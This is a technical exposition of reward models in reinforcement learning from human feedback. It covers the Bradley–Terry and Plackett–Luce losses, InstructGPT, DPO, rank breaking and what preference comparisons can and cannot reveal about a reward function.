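Akrour and colleagues trained a robot by fitting a scoring function to an expert's rankings and then searching for a policy with a high score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the same basic approach to Atari games and simulated robots, using deep neural networks for both the scoring function and the policy. This kind of scoring function is now called a reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used one to train InstructGPT, a language model from OpenAI. Both projects used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare outcomes, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a policy learns to produce outcomes with a high predicted reward.

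### The loss for one comparison

In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, a person watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The reward model gives a number to every step in a clip, based on what the agent observed and did. The clip's total, *R*, is the sum of these numbers. If each clip has the Bradley–Terry weight e^*R*, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

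P(clip 1 ≻ clip 2) = e^*R*₁ / (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*R*₁ − *R*₂))

Maximum likelihood estimation minimises the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities for the recorded choices. Let Δ be the total of the preferred clip minus the total of the rejected one. The loss for one comparison is then

loss = −ln P(preferred ≻ rejected) = ln(1 + e^−Δ)

Dekel and colleagues used this same loss, apart from the base of the logarithm, for single preferences in log-linear label ranking. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward model training as logistic regression on reward differences.

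Suppose the preferred clip has three steps with predicted rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the rejected clip has three with 0.1, 0.1 and 0. The totals are 1.0 and 0.2, so Δ = 0.8. The model gives the person's choice a probability of 0.690, and the loss is 0.371. The derivative of the loss is

d loss / dΔ = −1 / (1 + e^Δ)

which is minus the probability that the model gave to the opposite choice, here −0.310. A small increase in the preferred clip's total therefore lowers the loss by 0.310 times that increase, and a small decrease in the rejected clip's total has the same effect. Gradient descent changes the parameters θ of the reward model by

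step size × 0.310 × (gradient of *R*(preferred) − gradient of *R*(rejected))

Like a gradient step on the logistic loss, the online algorithm for constraint classification adds the features of the preferred option to the weights and subtracts those of the rejected one, but only when the current weights rank the two in the wrong order. A gradient step on the logistic loss always changes the weights, and changes them more when the model gave the observed choice a lower probability.

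All three steps of the preferred clip receive the same upward adjustment because the person did not say which of them was better. The reward model can learn which steps in a clip matter, a problem called temporal credit assignment, only from many comparisons. If steps with the robot upright appear mostly in preferred clips, their predicted rewards rise, while the adjustments to irrelevant steps tend to cancel.

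Christiano and colleagues modified the formula by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. The predicted probability of either choice then never falls below 5%, however large the difference in reward. The table shows how this changes the influence of a single comparison.

| Δ | Probability of the actual choice | Loss | Size of gradient | Size of gradient with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
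| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 0.8 | 0.690 | 0.371 | 0.310 | 0.287 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.450 |
| −0.8 | 0.310 | 1.171 | 0.690 | 0.585 |
| −5 | 0.007 | 5.007 | 0.993 | 0.107 |

In the last row, the person chose a clip that the model scores far lower than the other. The ordinary loss produces almost the largest possible adjustment, while the modified loss produces a much smaller one because the choice was probably a mistake.

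People could also answer that two clips were equally good or that they couldn't compare them. For equally good clips, the algorithm averaged the losses for the two choices. This average is lowest when the clips' total predicted rewards are equal. The algorithm discarded pairs that people couldn't compare, but the reward model still ranks those clips based on other comparisons.

### Training the agent and the reward model together

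Three processes run at the same time in the method of Christiano and colleagues:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the predicted rewards.
2. The system picks pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour and sends them to a person.
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons collected so far and passes its updated rewards to the agent.

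The agent can practise for thousands of hours while a person watches only a small fraction of its behaviour. To choose which pairs of clips to show the person, the researchers trained several reward models on different random samples of the comparisons and selected the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. They call this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

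The researchers hid the true rewards of eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games from the agents, and used them to measure the results. With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The results with 5,500 human comparisons per Atari game were more mixed. In the racing game Enduro, the same algorithm did better with human feedback than with the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. In Qbert, the agent didn't learn to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task without an existing reward function, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their own time.

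Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds on average to compare two clips. The team collected about 100 times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues, who had asked experts to judge whole trajectories, but used less than ten times as much human time. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame, so the team chose the shortest length at which people didn't spend most of their time working out what was happening.

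In another test, the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training. In Pong, some agents trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless, repetitive rallies. The early comparisons covered only the behaviour of an untrained agent, so the reward model captured only part of the true reward. A person's opinion of a clip need not change with the policy, unlike the action preferences of Fürnkranz and colleagues, but a better policy produces kinds of clips that the reward model was not trained on.

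### Comparing responses to a prompt

Ouyang and colleagues started with GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next word of text from the internet. About 40 contractors provided the human data, and training had three stages:

1. Contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learned from the rankings. This stage used about 33,000 prompts.
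3. The language model generated responses to about 31,000 prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization, adjusted it to increase their predicted reward.

The reward model was itself a language model. The researchers removed the last layer, which produces the scores for possible next words, and trained the network to output a single number *r*(*x*, *y*) for a prompt *x* and a response *y*. They used a network with 6 billion parameters even for the largest policy, which had 175 billion, because it saved computation and training a larger reward model could be unstable. If *y*_w is the preferred response and *y*_l the rejected one, the loss is

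loss = ln(1 + e^−(*r*(*x*, *y*_w) − *r*(*x*, *y*_l)))

This is the same loss as for clips, except that a single reward replaces the sum. Rewards of 1.2 and 0.4 again give a loss of 0.371. Because adding a constant to all the rewards doesn't change the loss, Ouyang and colleagues shifted them so that the contractors' own responses scored 0 on average.

In the third stage, the policy π did not maximise the predicted reward alone. It maximised the average of

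*r*(*x*, *y*) − β ln(π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*))

where π₀ is the imitation model from the first stage and β sets the strength of the second term. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π₀. If β = 0.1 and the policy has made a response 1,000 times as probable as it was under π₀, the penalty is about 0.69. This discourages the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model with unusual responses.

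Contractors preferred the responses of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They also preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. These results reflect the whole procedure, including the imitation stage, so they are weaker evidence of the reward model's accuracy. The reward model predicted about 72% of the choices of contractors who had supplied its training data and about 70% of the choices of other contractors.

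Both forms of the loss are still in use. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the Bradley–Terry version the canonical way to implement a reward model, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as simple and widely used. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) presents the trajectory version as the standard framework.

### The correspondence with label ranking

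A prompt has the same role as an instance in label ranking, because it is the situation in which someone compares the options. Other parts of the problem correspond less well:

| | Label ranking | Comparing clips | Comparing responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | A person, gene or state | Usually none, since the clips start in different states | A prompt |
| Options | A fixed, finite list | Any clips of behaviour | Any texts |
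| Description of the options | Only a name | Observations and actions | The words of the response |
| What the learner fits | A utility for each label, or a classifier for each pair | A reward for each step | A reward for a prompt and response |
| Use of the result | To predict a ranking | To train a policy | To train a policy |

The largest difference from label ranking is in the options. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and word fragments) can write about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token responses. No method could train a separate utility function for each response, let alone a classifier for each pair. Most responses in the training data also appear under only one prompt. A reward model must therefore score a new response by its content, which makes the task closer to object ranking. The score must also depend on the prompt, because the same response can be excellent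 for one prompt and useless for another.

An agent that ranks a short list of actions can take the top one, but a language model has too many possible responses to score them all. Reinforcement learning instead gradually makes high-scoring responses more probable, which can lead to responses unlike any that people compared.

### Dyad ranking

Researchers in label ranking had already studied a problem with this structure. *Dyad Ranking Using Plackett-Luce Models Based on Joint Feature Representations* (Schäfer and Hüllermeier, 2018) generalises label ranking by describing both the instances and the alternatives with features. A dyad is a pair (*x*, *y*) of an instance and an alternative. In contextual dyad ranking, all the dyads in one ranking share the same *x*, just as contractors rank several responses to one prompt.

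One of their methods gives each dyad the utility

*g*(*x*, *y*) = Σᵢⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ *x*ᵢ *y*ⱼ

and uses e^*g* as its Plackett–Luce weight. Each coefficient *W*ᵢⱼ applies to one combination of an instance feature and an alternative feature. For example, if *x*₁ is a traveller's age and *y*₁ is an apartment's distance from the beach, a negative *W*₁₁ means that distance counts against an apartment more for older travellers.

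Ordinary label ranking is the special case in which the labels have no descriptions, so each can be represented by a vector with a 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere. The utility of label *j* is then Σᵢ *W*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ, so each label has its own coefficients, as in the linear Plackett–Luce method of Cheng and colleagues.

Schäfer and Hüllermeier's *Plackett-Luce Networks for Dyad Ranking* replaces the fixed formula with a neural network called PLNet. PLNet takes *x* and *y* as inputs, outputs one utility and learns by maximising the Plackett–Luce probability of the training rankings. A reward model for a language model has the same design but uses a much larger network that takes text as input. In a test with artificial data, PLNet reached a Kendall coefficient of 0.944, while the fixed formula scored between 0.380 and 0.852, depending on which features the researchers supplied. The test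 favoured PLNet because a network of the same type had generated the data, but it still shows how much a fixed formula can depend on well-chosen features.

On 16 standard label ranking datasets without label features, PLNet had an average rank of 2.1 among five methods, about the same as 2.2 for RPC with linear classifiers. PLNet did much better on the vowel data, with 0.805 against 0.644. It did worse on a dataset with only 194 instances and 16 labels, with 0.514 against 0.632, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. A flexible scoring function therefore needs enough data. Reward models start from a network already trained on a large amount of text, which reduces the number of comparisons they need.

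### Influence and resemblance

The similarity between these methods does not show that one came from the other. Bradley and Terry published their model in 1952, about half a century before computer scientists formulated label ranking, and label ranking and RLHF both took it from statistics. Search engine researchers also used the logistic loss before RLHF researchers did. According to Schäfer and Hüllermeier, the 2005 method RankNet trained a neural network to score items using pairwise comparisons and the same kind of loss.

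Christiano and colleagues attribute their formula to Bradley and Terry, relate it to Luce's work on choice, and compare it with the Elo ratings of chess players. They write that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as two papers by Akrour and colleagues, and that their way of collecting comparisons closely follows a 2012 paper by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli. They also cite Fürnkranz and colleagues' 2012 action-ranking paper as work on the general problem of reinforcement learning from preferences. They cite none of the main papers on label ranking itself.

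Ouyang and colleagues trace their method to Christiano and colleagues and to later work on summarising text. They cite no paper with Bradley, Luce, Fürnkranz or Hüllermeier as first author. The documented origin of RLHF is therefore preference-based reinforcement learning, and label ranking is one of several related subjects.

Thies and colleagues claim more broadly that preference learning has contributed significantly to the fine-tuning of language models. That is reasonable for preference learning as a whole, which includes the work of Akrour and colleagues, but it doesn't follow that label ranking algorithms such as RPC had the same influence.

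### Splitting a ranking into pairs

Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to rank four to nine responses at a time, because this was faster than collecting separate comparisons. They converted each ranking of *K* responses into *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, or 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine.

Pairs taken from a ranking are not independent. Three separate comparisons of *a*, *b* and *c* have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, but a ranking allows only six. Once a contractor has placed *a* above *b* and *b* above *c*, the pair *a* ≻ *c* adds no new judgement. A mistake about one response can also affect all the pairs that contain that response.

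At first, Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all the rankings into one dataset. Each response then appeared in up to *K* − 1 separate updates, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses. This also saved computation, because the reward model scored each response only once.

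Dependence between pairs from the same ranking doesn't by itself bias the estimated rewards. If the rankings follow a Plackett–Luce model, each pair follows a Bradley–Terry model with the same weights. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) also uses this property. Under this model, the expected gradient of each pair's loss is zero at the true rewards. The expected gradient of the total loss is then also zero, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the terms are dependent. With enough data, the pairwise loss therefore leads to the correct rewards.

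This argument requires all the pairs. Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, studied the conversion of rankings into pairs, called rank breaking, and found that some ways of doing it give inconsistent estimates, which remain wrong however much data there is. One is to keep only neighbours in the ranking, so that *abc* gives *a* ≻ *b* and *b* ≻ *c* but not *a* ≻ *c*. With Plackett–Luce weights of 4, 2 and 1, the expected odds are:

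| Pair | True odds | Odds in all pairs | Odds in neighbouring pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* over *b* | 2 | 2 | 1.72 |
| *b* over *c* | 2 | 2 | 1.84 |
| *a* over *c* | 4 | 4 | 2.75 |

The labels *a* and *c* are not neighbours in *abc* or *cba*. Discarding this pair from both rankings removes many more wins for *a* than for *c*, because *abc* is eight times as probable as *cba*. The remaining data make the difference between *a* and *c* look too small.

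Even with all the pairs, the result depends on the Plackett–Luce assumption. Thies and colleagues trained RPC on two real-world datasets, then converted its pairwise probabilities into Plackett–Luce weights. RPC's pairwise probabilities were well calibrated, but those from the converted model were not. Thies and colleagues attribute the difference to rank breaking.

### Losses for whole rankings

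The alternative is to use the Plackett–Luce probability of the whole ranking. If the responses in order from best to worst have rewards *r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*_K, the loss is

loss = Σₖ [ln(e^*r*ₖ + e^*r*ₖ₊₁ + … + e^*r*_K) − *r*ₖ]

*Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (2025) uses the names Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce interchangeably, because the two models agree for pairs.

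For three responses with rewards of ln 4, ln 2 and 0, the ranking *abc* has probability 8/21 and a loss of 0.965. The losses of the three separate pairs add up to 1.034. The two methods also adjust the rewards differently:

| Response | Gradient, whole ranking | Gradient, sum of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | −0.429 | −0.533 |
| *b* | −0.048 | 0 |
| *c* | 0.476 | 0.533 |

A negative gradient means training raises the reward. In the sum of pairs, *b*'s win over *c* exactly cancels its loss to *a*, because the model gave each result a probability of 2/3. The loss for the whole ranking treats it as two choices, one among three responses and one between the remaining two.

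Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared the two methods for reward functions that are linear in known features. They proved that the estimates from both methods converge to the true reward under the Plackett–Luce model, but that those from whole rankings have a smaller variance when there is a lot of data.

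The size of the difference is easiest to calculate when all the responses are equally good. For that case, the following table shows how many independent comparisons between randomly chosen pairs of the same responses would give estimates as precise as those from one ranking.

| Responses ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Independent comparisons, pairwise loss | Independent comparisons, whole-ranking loss |
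|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.25 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 15 | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| 9 | 36 | 10.8 | 12.3 |

Under the pairwise loss, the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses therefore give about as much information as 11 independent comparisons. Someone who treated the pairs as independent would underestimate the variance by a factor of more than three. Switching to the whole-ranking loss gains about 14% for nine responses and 6% for four. This modest improvement depends on people ranking responses as the Plackett–Luce model assumes, in a process that *Modelling rankings in R* (2018) describes as a sequence of independent choices. A contractor who orders the bottom half of a list carelessly would violate that assumption.

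The Plackett–Luce formula is also useful for evaluating reward models. The RewardBench 2 benchmark mostly tests whether a model gives the best of four responses the highest score. Thies and colleagues used the formula to convert the four scores into a probability that each response is best, which let them check the models' confidence as well as their accuracy.

### Maximising an uncertain reward

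A reward estimate that is accurate on average can still produce a bad policy. Zhu and colleagues proved that the error in the estimated reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons, but they measured it mainly in the directions that the data cover. They also constructed cases in which always choosing the response with the highest estimated reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however large *n* is.

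A reward model can overestimate responses that appear in few comparisons. Suppose a poor response appears in only one comparison and wins it by chance. Maximum likelihood gives it the highest reward the model allows, because the response has no recorded losses. When there are many such responses, a policy trained to maximize the estimated reward is likely to find one whose estimate is too high.

Zhu and colleagues show that a pessimistic estimate, which lowers the reward of responses that the data cover poorly, avoids this failure. The resulting policy's shortfall also shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, provided that the data cover the best responses well enough. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a KL penalty like the one Ouyang and colleagues used can serve the same purpose in practice. It is only a rough substitute, since it measures how improbable a response was under the starting model, not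 how many comparisons support its reward.

### Direct preference optimisation

The KL penalty also makes it possible to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced this method in 2023, in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO). For a given prompt, the policy that maximises the expected reward minus the KL penalty is

π(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) e^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

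where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, call this policy π*. The objective for any policy π equals β ln *Z*(*x*) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π*.

Solving the formula for the reward gives

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β ln(π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)) + β ln *Z*(*x*)

*Z*(*x*) would require a sum over every possible response, but it is the same for two responses to one prompt. It therefore cancels in the difference between their rewards. Writing *h*(*y*) for the first term and substituting it into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss:

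loss = ln(1 + e^−(*h*(*y*_w) − *h*(*y*_l)))

The language model both generates responses and provides the reward, which is the change in a response's probability since the start of training. Training needs neither a separate reward model nor newly generated responses.

In Bradley–Terry terms, the weight of a response is (π/π₀)^β. Suppose β = 0.1, and training has made response *b* 1,024 times as probable as before while leaving *c* unchanged. Their weights are 2 and 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers *b* is only 2/3. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so a 1,024-fold increase spread evenly over 100 words raises the probability of each by only about 7%. The loss depends only on the ratio of the two responses' weights, so it can also fall while both responses become less probable, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls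 by a larger factor.

The same substitution works for whole rankings. If *y*₁, …, *y*_K are the responses from best to worst, the Plackett–Luce form of DPO is

loss = Σₖ [ln(e^*h*(*y*ₖ) + … + e^*h*(*y*_K)) − *h*(*y*ₖ)]

Here *Z*(*x*) would multiply every weight by the same factor, which does not change Plackett–Luce probabilities. If training has also made a third response, *a*, 1,048,576 times as probable, the weights of *a*, *b* and *c* are 4, 2 and 1. The ranking *abc* has a probability of 8/21 and a loss of 0.965, the same as with a reward model whose rewards are ln 4, ln 2 and 0.

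Listwise losses use a whole ranked list at once. One of them, the Plackett–Luce loss, gives every stage of the ranking equal weight, although a developer may care mainly about the best response. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) therefore borrowed other objectives from research on search engines. Its main method, LiPO-λ, compares pairs of responses and gives more weight to those whose reversal would most damage the ranking, especially near the top. The paper reports that LiPO-λ outperformed DPO on several tasks. The improvement may come from these weights as well as from longer lists, so it is not direct evidence for the Plackett–Luce model.

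## What an ordering reveals about a reward

A label ranker succeeds if it puts the options in the right order. A policy that maximises expected reward also depends on the sizes of the differences, because it may have to choose between a certain result and a gamble. Suppose a judge always prefers outcome *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*. One policy always produces *B*, and another produces *A* or *C* with equal probability. Both of these reward functions fit the judge's answers:

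| Rewards of *A*, *B* and *C* | Expected reward, always *B* | Expected reward, *A* or *C* | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.9, 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Always *B* |
| 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | *A* or *C* |

If the judge makes no errors, more comparisons of the three outcomes cannot settle the choice, because any reward for *B* between 0 and 1 predicts the same answers. Economists call a utility function ordinal if only the order of its values has meaning, and cardinal if the relative sizes of the differences between them do too.

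An order is enough when the agent can obtain any outcome for certain, since it then picks the top-ranked outcome, *A*. The sizes of the differences in reward matter when actions have uncertain results, or when improving the outcome in one situation makes it worse in another.

### Sizes from inconsistent answers

A judge's inconsistency can supply the missing sizes. Under the logistic form of the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 0.1 gives a preference rate of 52.5%, and a gap of 0.9 gives 71.1%. The two reward functions therefore predict different rates:

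| Comparison | Rewards 1, 0.9, 0 | Rewards 1, 0.1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| *A* over *B* | 52.5% | 71.1% |
| *B* over *C* | 71.1% | 52.5% |
| *A* over *C* | 73.1% | 73.1% |

To choose between the policies, the learner only has to determine which pair the judge ranks more consistently, *A* and *B* or *B* and *C*. With about 53 comparisons of each pair, the expected difference between the two observed rates is twice its standard error.

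This works only if the error model is right. A judge who erred 10% of the time on every pair would produce three rates of 90%, which carry no information about the reward of *B*.

Error-free comparisons can also reveal sizes if each trajectory contains several outcomes and the judge adds up their rewards. For example, the judge could compare a trajectory containing *B* twice with one containing *A* and then *C*. The totals are 1.8 and 1 under the first reward function, but 0.2 and 1 under the second, so a single answer would rule out one of the two functions.

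### Finding the best policy from comparisons

*Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) studies when comparisons of trajectories are enough to find the policy with the highest expected reward. It gives an example in which counting wins picks the worse policy. One policy earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, and another always earns 0.01. The first has ten times the expected reward of the second, but an error-free judge prefers its trajectory only 10% of the time.

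They then prove that error-free comparisons of trajectories can produce a cycle among policies, as they can among actions. The proof uses three policies, here called X, Y and Z:

| Policy | Possible rewards | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 (20%) or 0.01 (80%) | 0.208 |
| Y | 0.02 (always) | 0.020 |
| Z | 0.5 (60%) or 0 (40%) | 0.300 |

In one example, policy Y beats policy X in 80% of comparisons, Z beats Y in 60%, and X beats Z in 52%. Xu and colleagues conclude that there may be no unique optimal policy, but Z clearly has the highest expected reward. No policy in the example beats each of the others more than half the time, so a learner that only counts wins has no reason to select Z.

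Their positive results therefore require an assumption about policies. If one policy's expected reward from some state exceeds another's by *d*, its trajectory must win with a probability of at least 1/2 + *C*₀*d*, for some fixed positive constant *C*₀. Xu and colleagues prove that either of two conditions is sufficient:

- The probability that one trajectory beats another is 1/2 plus a constant multiple of the difference in reward.
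- The environment involves no chance, and the better trajectory always wins with the same probability, which is above one half and may be 1.

Logistic errors in comparing trajectories do not guarantee the assumption. If the errors are rare enough, the cycle among X, Y and Z remains.

Under this assumption, their algorithm starts with the last decision and works backwards. In each state, the judge compares pairs of roll-outs that start with different actions and then follow the policy already chosen for the later steps. Fürnkranz and colleagues left open the question of when preferences between actions are enough to find a globally optimal policy, and the assumption is a partial answer.

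Suppose there are *S* states, *A* actions and *H* decisions in each trajectory. With a simulator, the algorithm finds a policy within ε of the highest expected reward, with probability at least 1 − δ, using a number of comparisons of the order

*H*²*SA* log(*S*/δ) / ε²

Halving the permitted shortfall thus quadruples the number of comparisons needed. This figure also requires strong stochastic transitivity, which here means that the best of three policies beats the worst at least as often as it beats the middle one, and at least as often as the middle one beats the worst. A second algorithm, which works without a simulator, needs a similar number of comparisons but more steps in the environment, because it must first learn to reach each state. Both guarantees concern the policy, and neither algorithm estimates the hidden reward function. The experiments used simulated judges.

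### Shift and scale

Even unlimited comparisons with logistic errors between responses to the same prompt *x* determine their rewards only up to a shift *f*(*x*), which can differ between prompts. The utilities in a Plackett–Luce model are also determined only up to a shift. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), utilities are meaningfully comparable only between items connected by similar training comparisons, so a score of 3 for a poem and 2 for a mathematical proof need not mean that the poem is the better response.

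This shift does not affect the policy that training aims for. With the KL penalty, the objective for one prompt becomes

Σ_y π(*y* | *x*) [*r*(*x*, *y*) + *f*(*x*) − β ln(π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*))]

The probabilities π(*y* | *x*) add up to 1, so the new term contributes *f*(*x*) under every policy. This adds a constant to the objective, so its optimum stays the same.

Adding a constant to every step's reward can change the best policy when trajectories vary in length. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. If 2 is added to each step's reward, the agent gains 1 point per step instead, and the best policy is to avoid the goal. Two clips of equal length still differ in total reward by the same amount, so the predicted preference between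 them does not change. In the paper's grid tasks, learning from summed rewards performed catastrophically without a correction for this problem.

The scale also can't be determined without knowing the judge's noise level τ, which divides the reward difference in the logistic formula. Rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 with τ = 1 give the same probabilities as rewards of 10, 9 and 0 with τ = 10. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change which policy has the highest expected reward, but it does change the balance between reward and KL penalty. Suppose two responses are equally probable under π₀, their rewards differ by 0.9, and β = 0.5. The optimal policy gives the better response a probability of 86%, or 97% if the fitted rewards are twice as large. A developer can compensate by choosing a larger β, but a single β can't correct for a judge whose noise level varies from prompt to prompt.

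### Rewards that fit the same comparisons

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which reward functions remain possible even with unlimited data. They call a reward function partially identifiable if several candidates fit the data equally well. This ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if all the candidates lead to the same result, such as the same optimal policies.

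Some of their results for comparisons are as follows, where a transition is one step from a state to the next:

| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Fragments of trajectories, logistic errors, known noise level | Only the rewards of impossible transitions |
| Whole trajectories, logistic errors, known noise level | Potential shaping and the rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Fragments of trajectories, no errors | The scale and the rewards of impossible transitions, and in some environments the relative sizes of rewards |
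| Lotteries over whole trajectories, no errors | The scale, potential shaping and the rewards of unreachable transitions |

Potential shaping adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from state *s* to *s*′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount factor. Over a whole trajectory, the added terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting state. If Φ has the same value at every starting state, the returns of all trajectories change by the same amount, so neither the comparisons nor the optimal policies change. Fragments can start and end at any state, so comparing them distinguishes the shaped reward from the original.

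Comparisons with logistic errors thus reveal more about the reward than error-free comparisons do. For most of the data sources that Skalse and colleagues analyse, the remaining ambiguity does not affect the optimal policy as long as the environment stays the same. Error-free comparisons are an exception when the environment involves chance, as in the opening example. The analysis assumes unlimited data and a judge who behaves exactly as the model describes.

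*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes a robust method for dealing with the whole set of rewards that fit the data, because more feedback may be unavailable and stronger assumptions unjustified. But caution alone does not always settle a choice. In the opening example, always choosing *B* can fall short of the better policy by almost 0.5 if the reward of *B* is near 0, and the gamble can fall short by almost 0.5 if that reward is near 1.

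### Judging rewards or judging decisions

All these results assume that people compare the total reward within each trajectory or clip. Knox and colleagues dispute this. In one of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall it has not yet hit, and another shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because it ends before the crash, but most people would probably prefer the second.

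They propose that people judge clips by regret, which measures how far the decisions fall short of the best ones. Let *V*\*(*s*) be the highest expected total reward obtainable from state *s*, and let *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) be the highest obtainable if the agent first takes action *a*. Then

regret(clip) = Σₜ [*V*\*(*s*ₜ) − *Q*\*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)]

The logistic formula stays the same, with the negative of a clip's regret in place of its total reward.

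Suppose a robot starts five steps from its goal and each step has a reward of −1. A clip of two steps towards the goal has a regret of 0. Each step away adds 2 to the regret, 1 for the step itself and 1 for the step back, so a clip of two steps away has a regret of 4. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time, while the regret model predicts that they will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

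Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify a reward function with the correct set of optimal policies, even if the judge never errs. This holds because the clips with zero regret, which rank highest, contain only optimal actions and together cover all of them.

They show that summed rewards lack this property with a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one that is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10 points. An error-free judge of summed rewards prefers winning to safety and safety to losing whether the prize is 9 or 11, even though the risky action is worth taking only if the prize is 11. With a prize of 11, a judge of regret would prefer the risky action even in clips where it lost. This judge has already weighed the gamble against the safe result, so the information about reward sizes comes from the judge's knowledge of the best decision.

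The researchers tested the two models with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants learned to steer a delivery van around a grid, with rewards in dollars, such as $50 for reaching the destination and −$50 for hitting a sheep. They then compared pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. The average loss on held-out answers was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing, which is equivalent to giving each actual answer a probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%. The regret model predicted better, but neither model predicted individual answers well.

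When each training set contained between about 18 and 90 preferences, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often than the other model did. With about 180 or more, both models always produced near-optimal policies. The experiment used one environment with no chance events, and participants already knew the rewards.

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), Knox and others point out that when people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by summed reward, the learner fits the optimal advantage function, which is the negative of each action's regret. If the fit is exact, using this function as a reward still favours the right policy, because optimal actions score 0 and all others score less. This may help explain why the usual method works well even though it describes people's choices poorly.

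The distinction largely disappears when a language model gives a single response. The regret is then *V*\*(*x*) − *r*(*x*, *y*), and *V*\*(*x*) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when people compare two responses to the same prompt. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) expect the choice of preference model to matter more for language models trained on longer sequences of decisions.

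### When the judge has false beliefs

The regret model requires the judge to know which decisions are best. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, show how a false belief can distort the learned reward. In their example, a robot searches for treasure on a grid, and the judge wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right, close to the treasure. The judge therefore prefers a clip in which the robot moves left. A learner that uses the true layout, and models the judge as knowing it too, infers a large reward on the left.

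They propose instead that people judge a clip by its bootstrapped return,

*r*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + … + *r*(*s*_T−1, *a*_T−1) + *V*(*s*_T)

where *V* is the judge's own estimate of the reward still to come. The estimate can be wrong. In the grid example, the learner can attribute the preference for moving left to a high value of *V* there, and leave the reward at the treasure. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under two axioms, any *r* and *V* that fit all the judge's preferences between clips contain an *r* that correctly ranks lotteries over complete futures. One axiom requires that some reward function can represent the judge's preferences over such lotteries. The other requires the judge to prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it.

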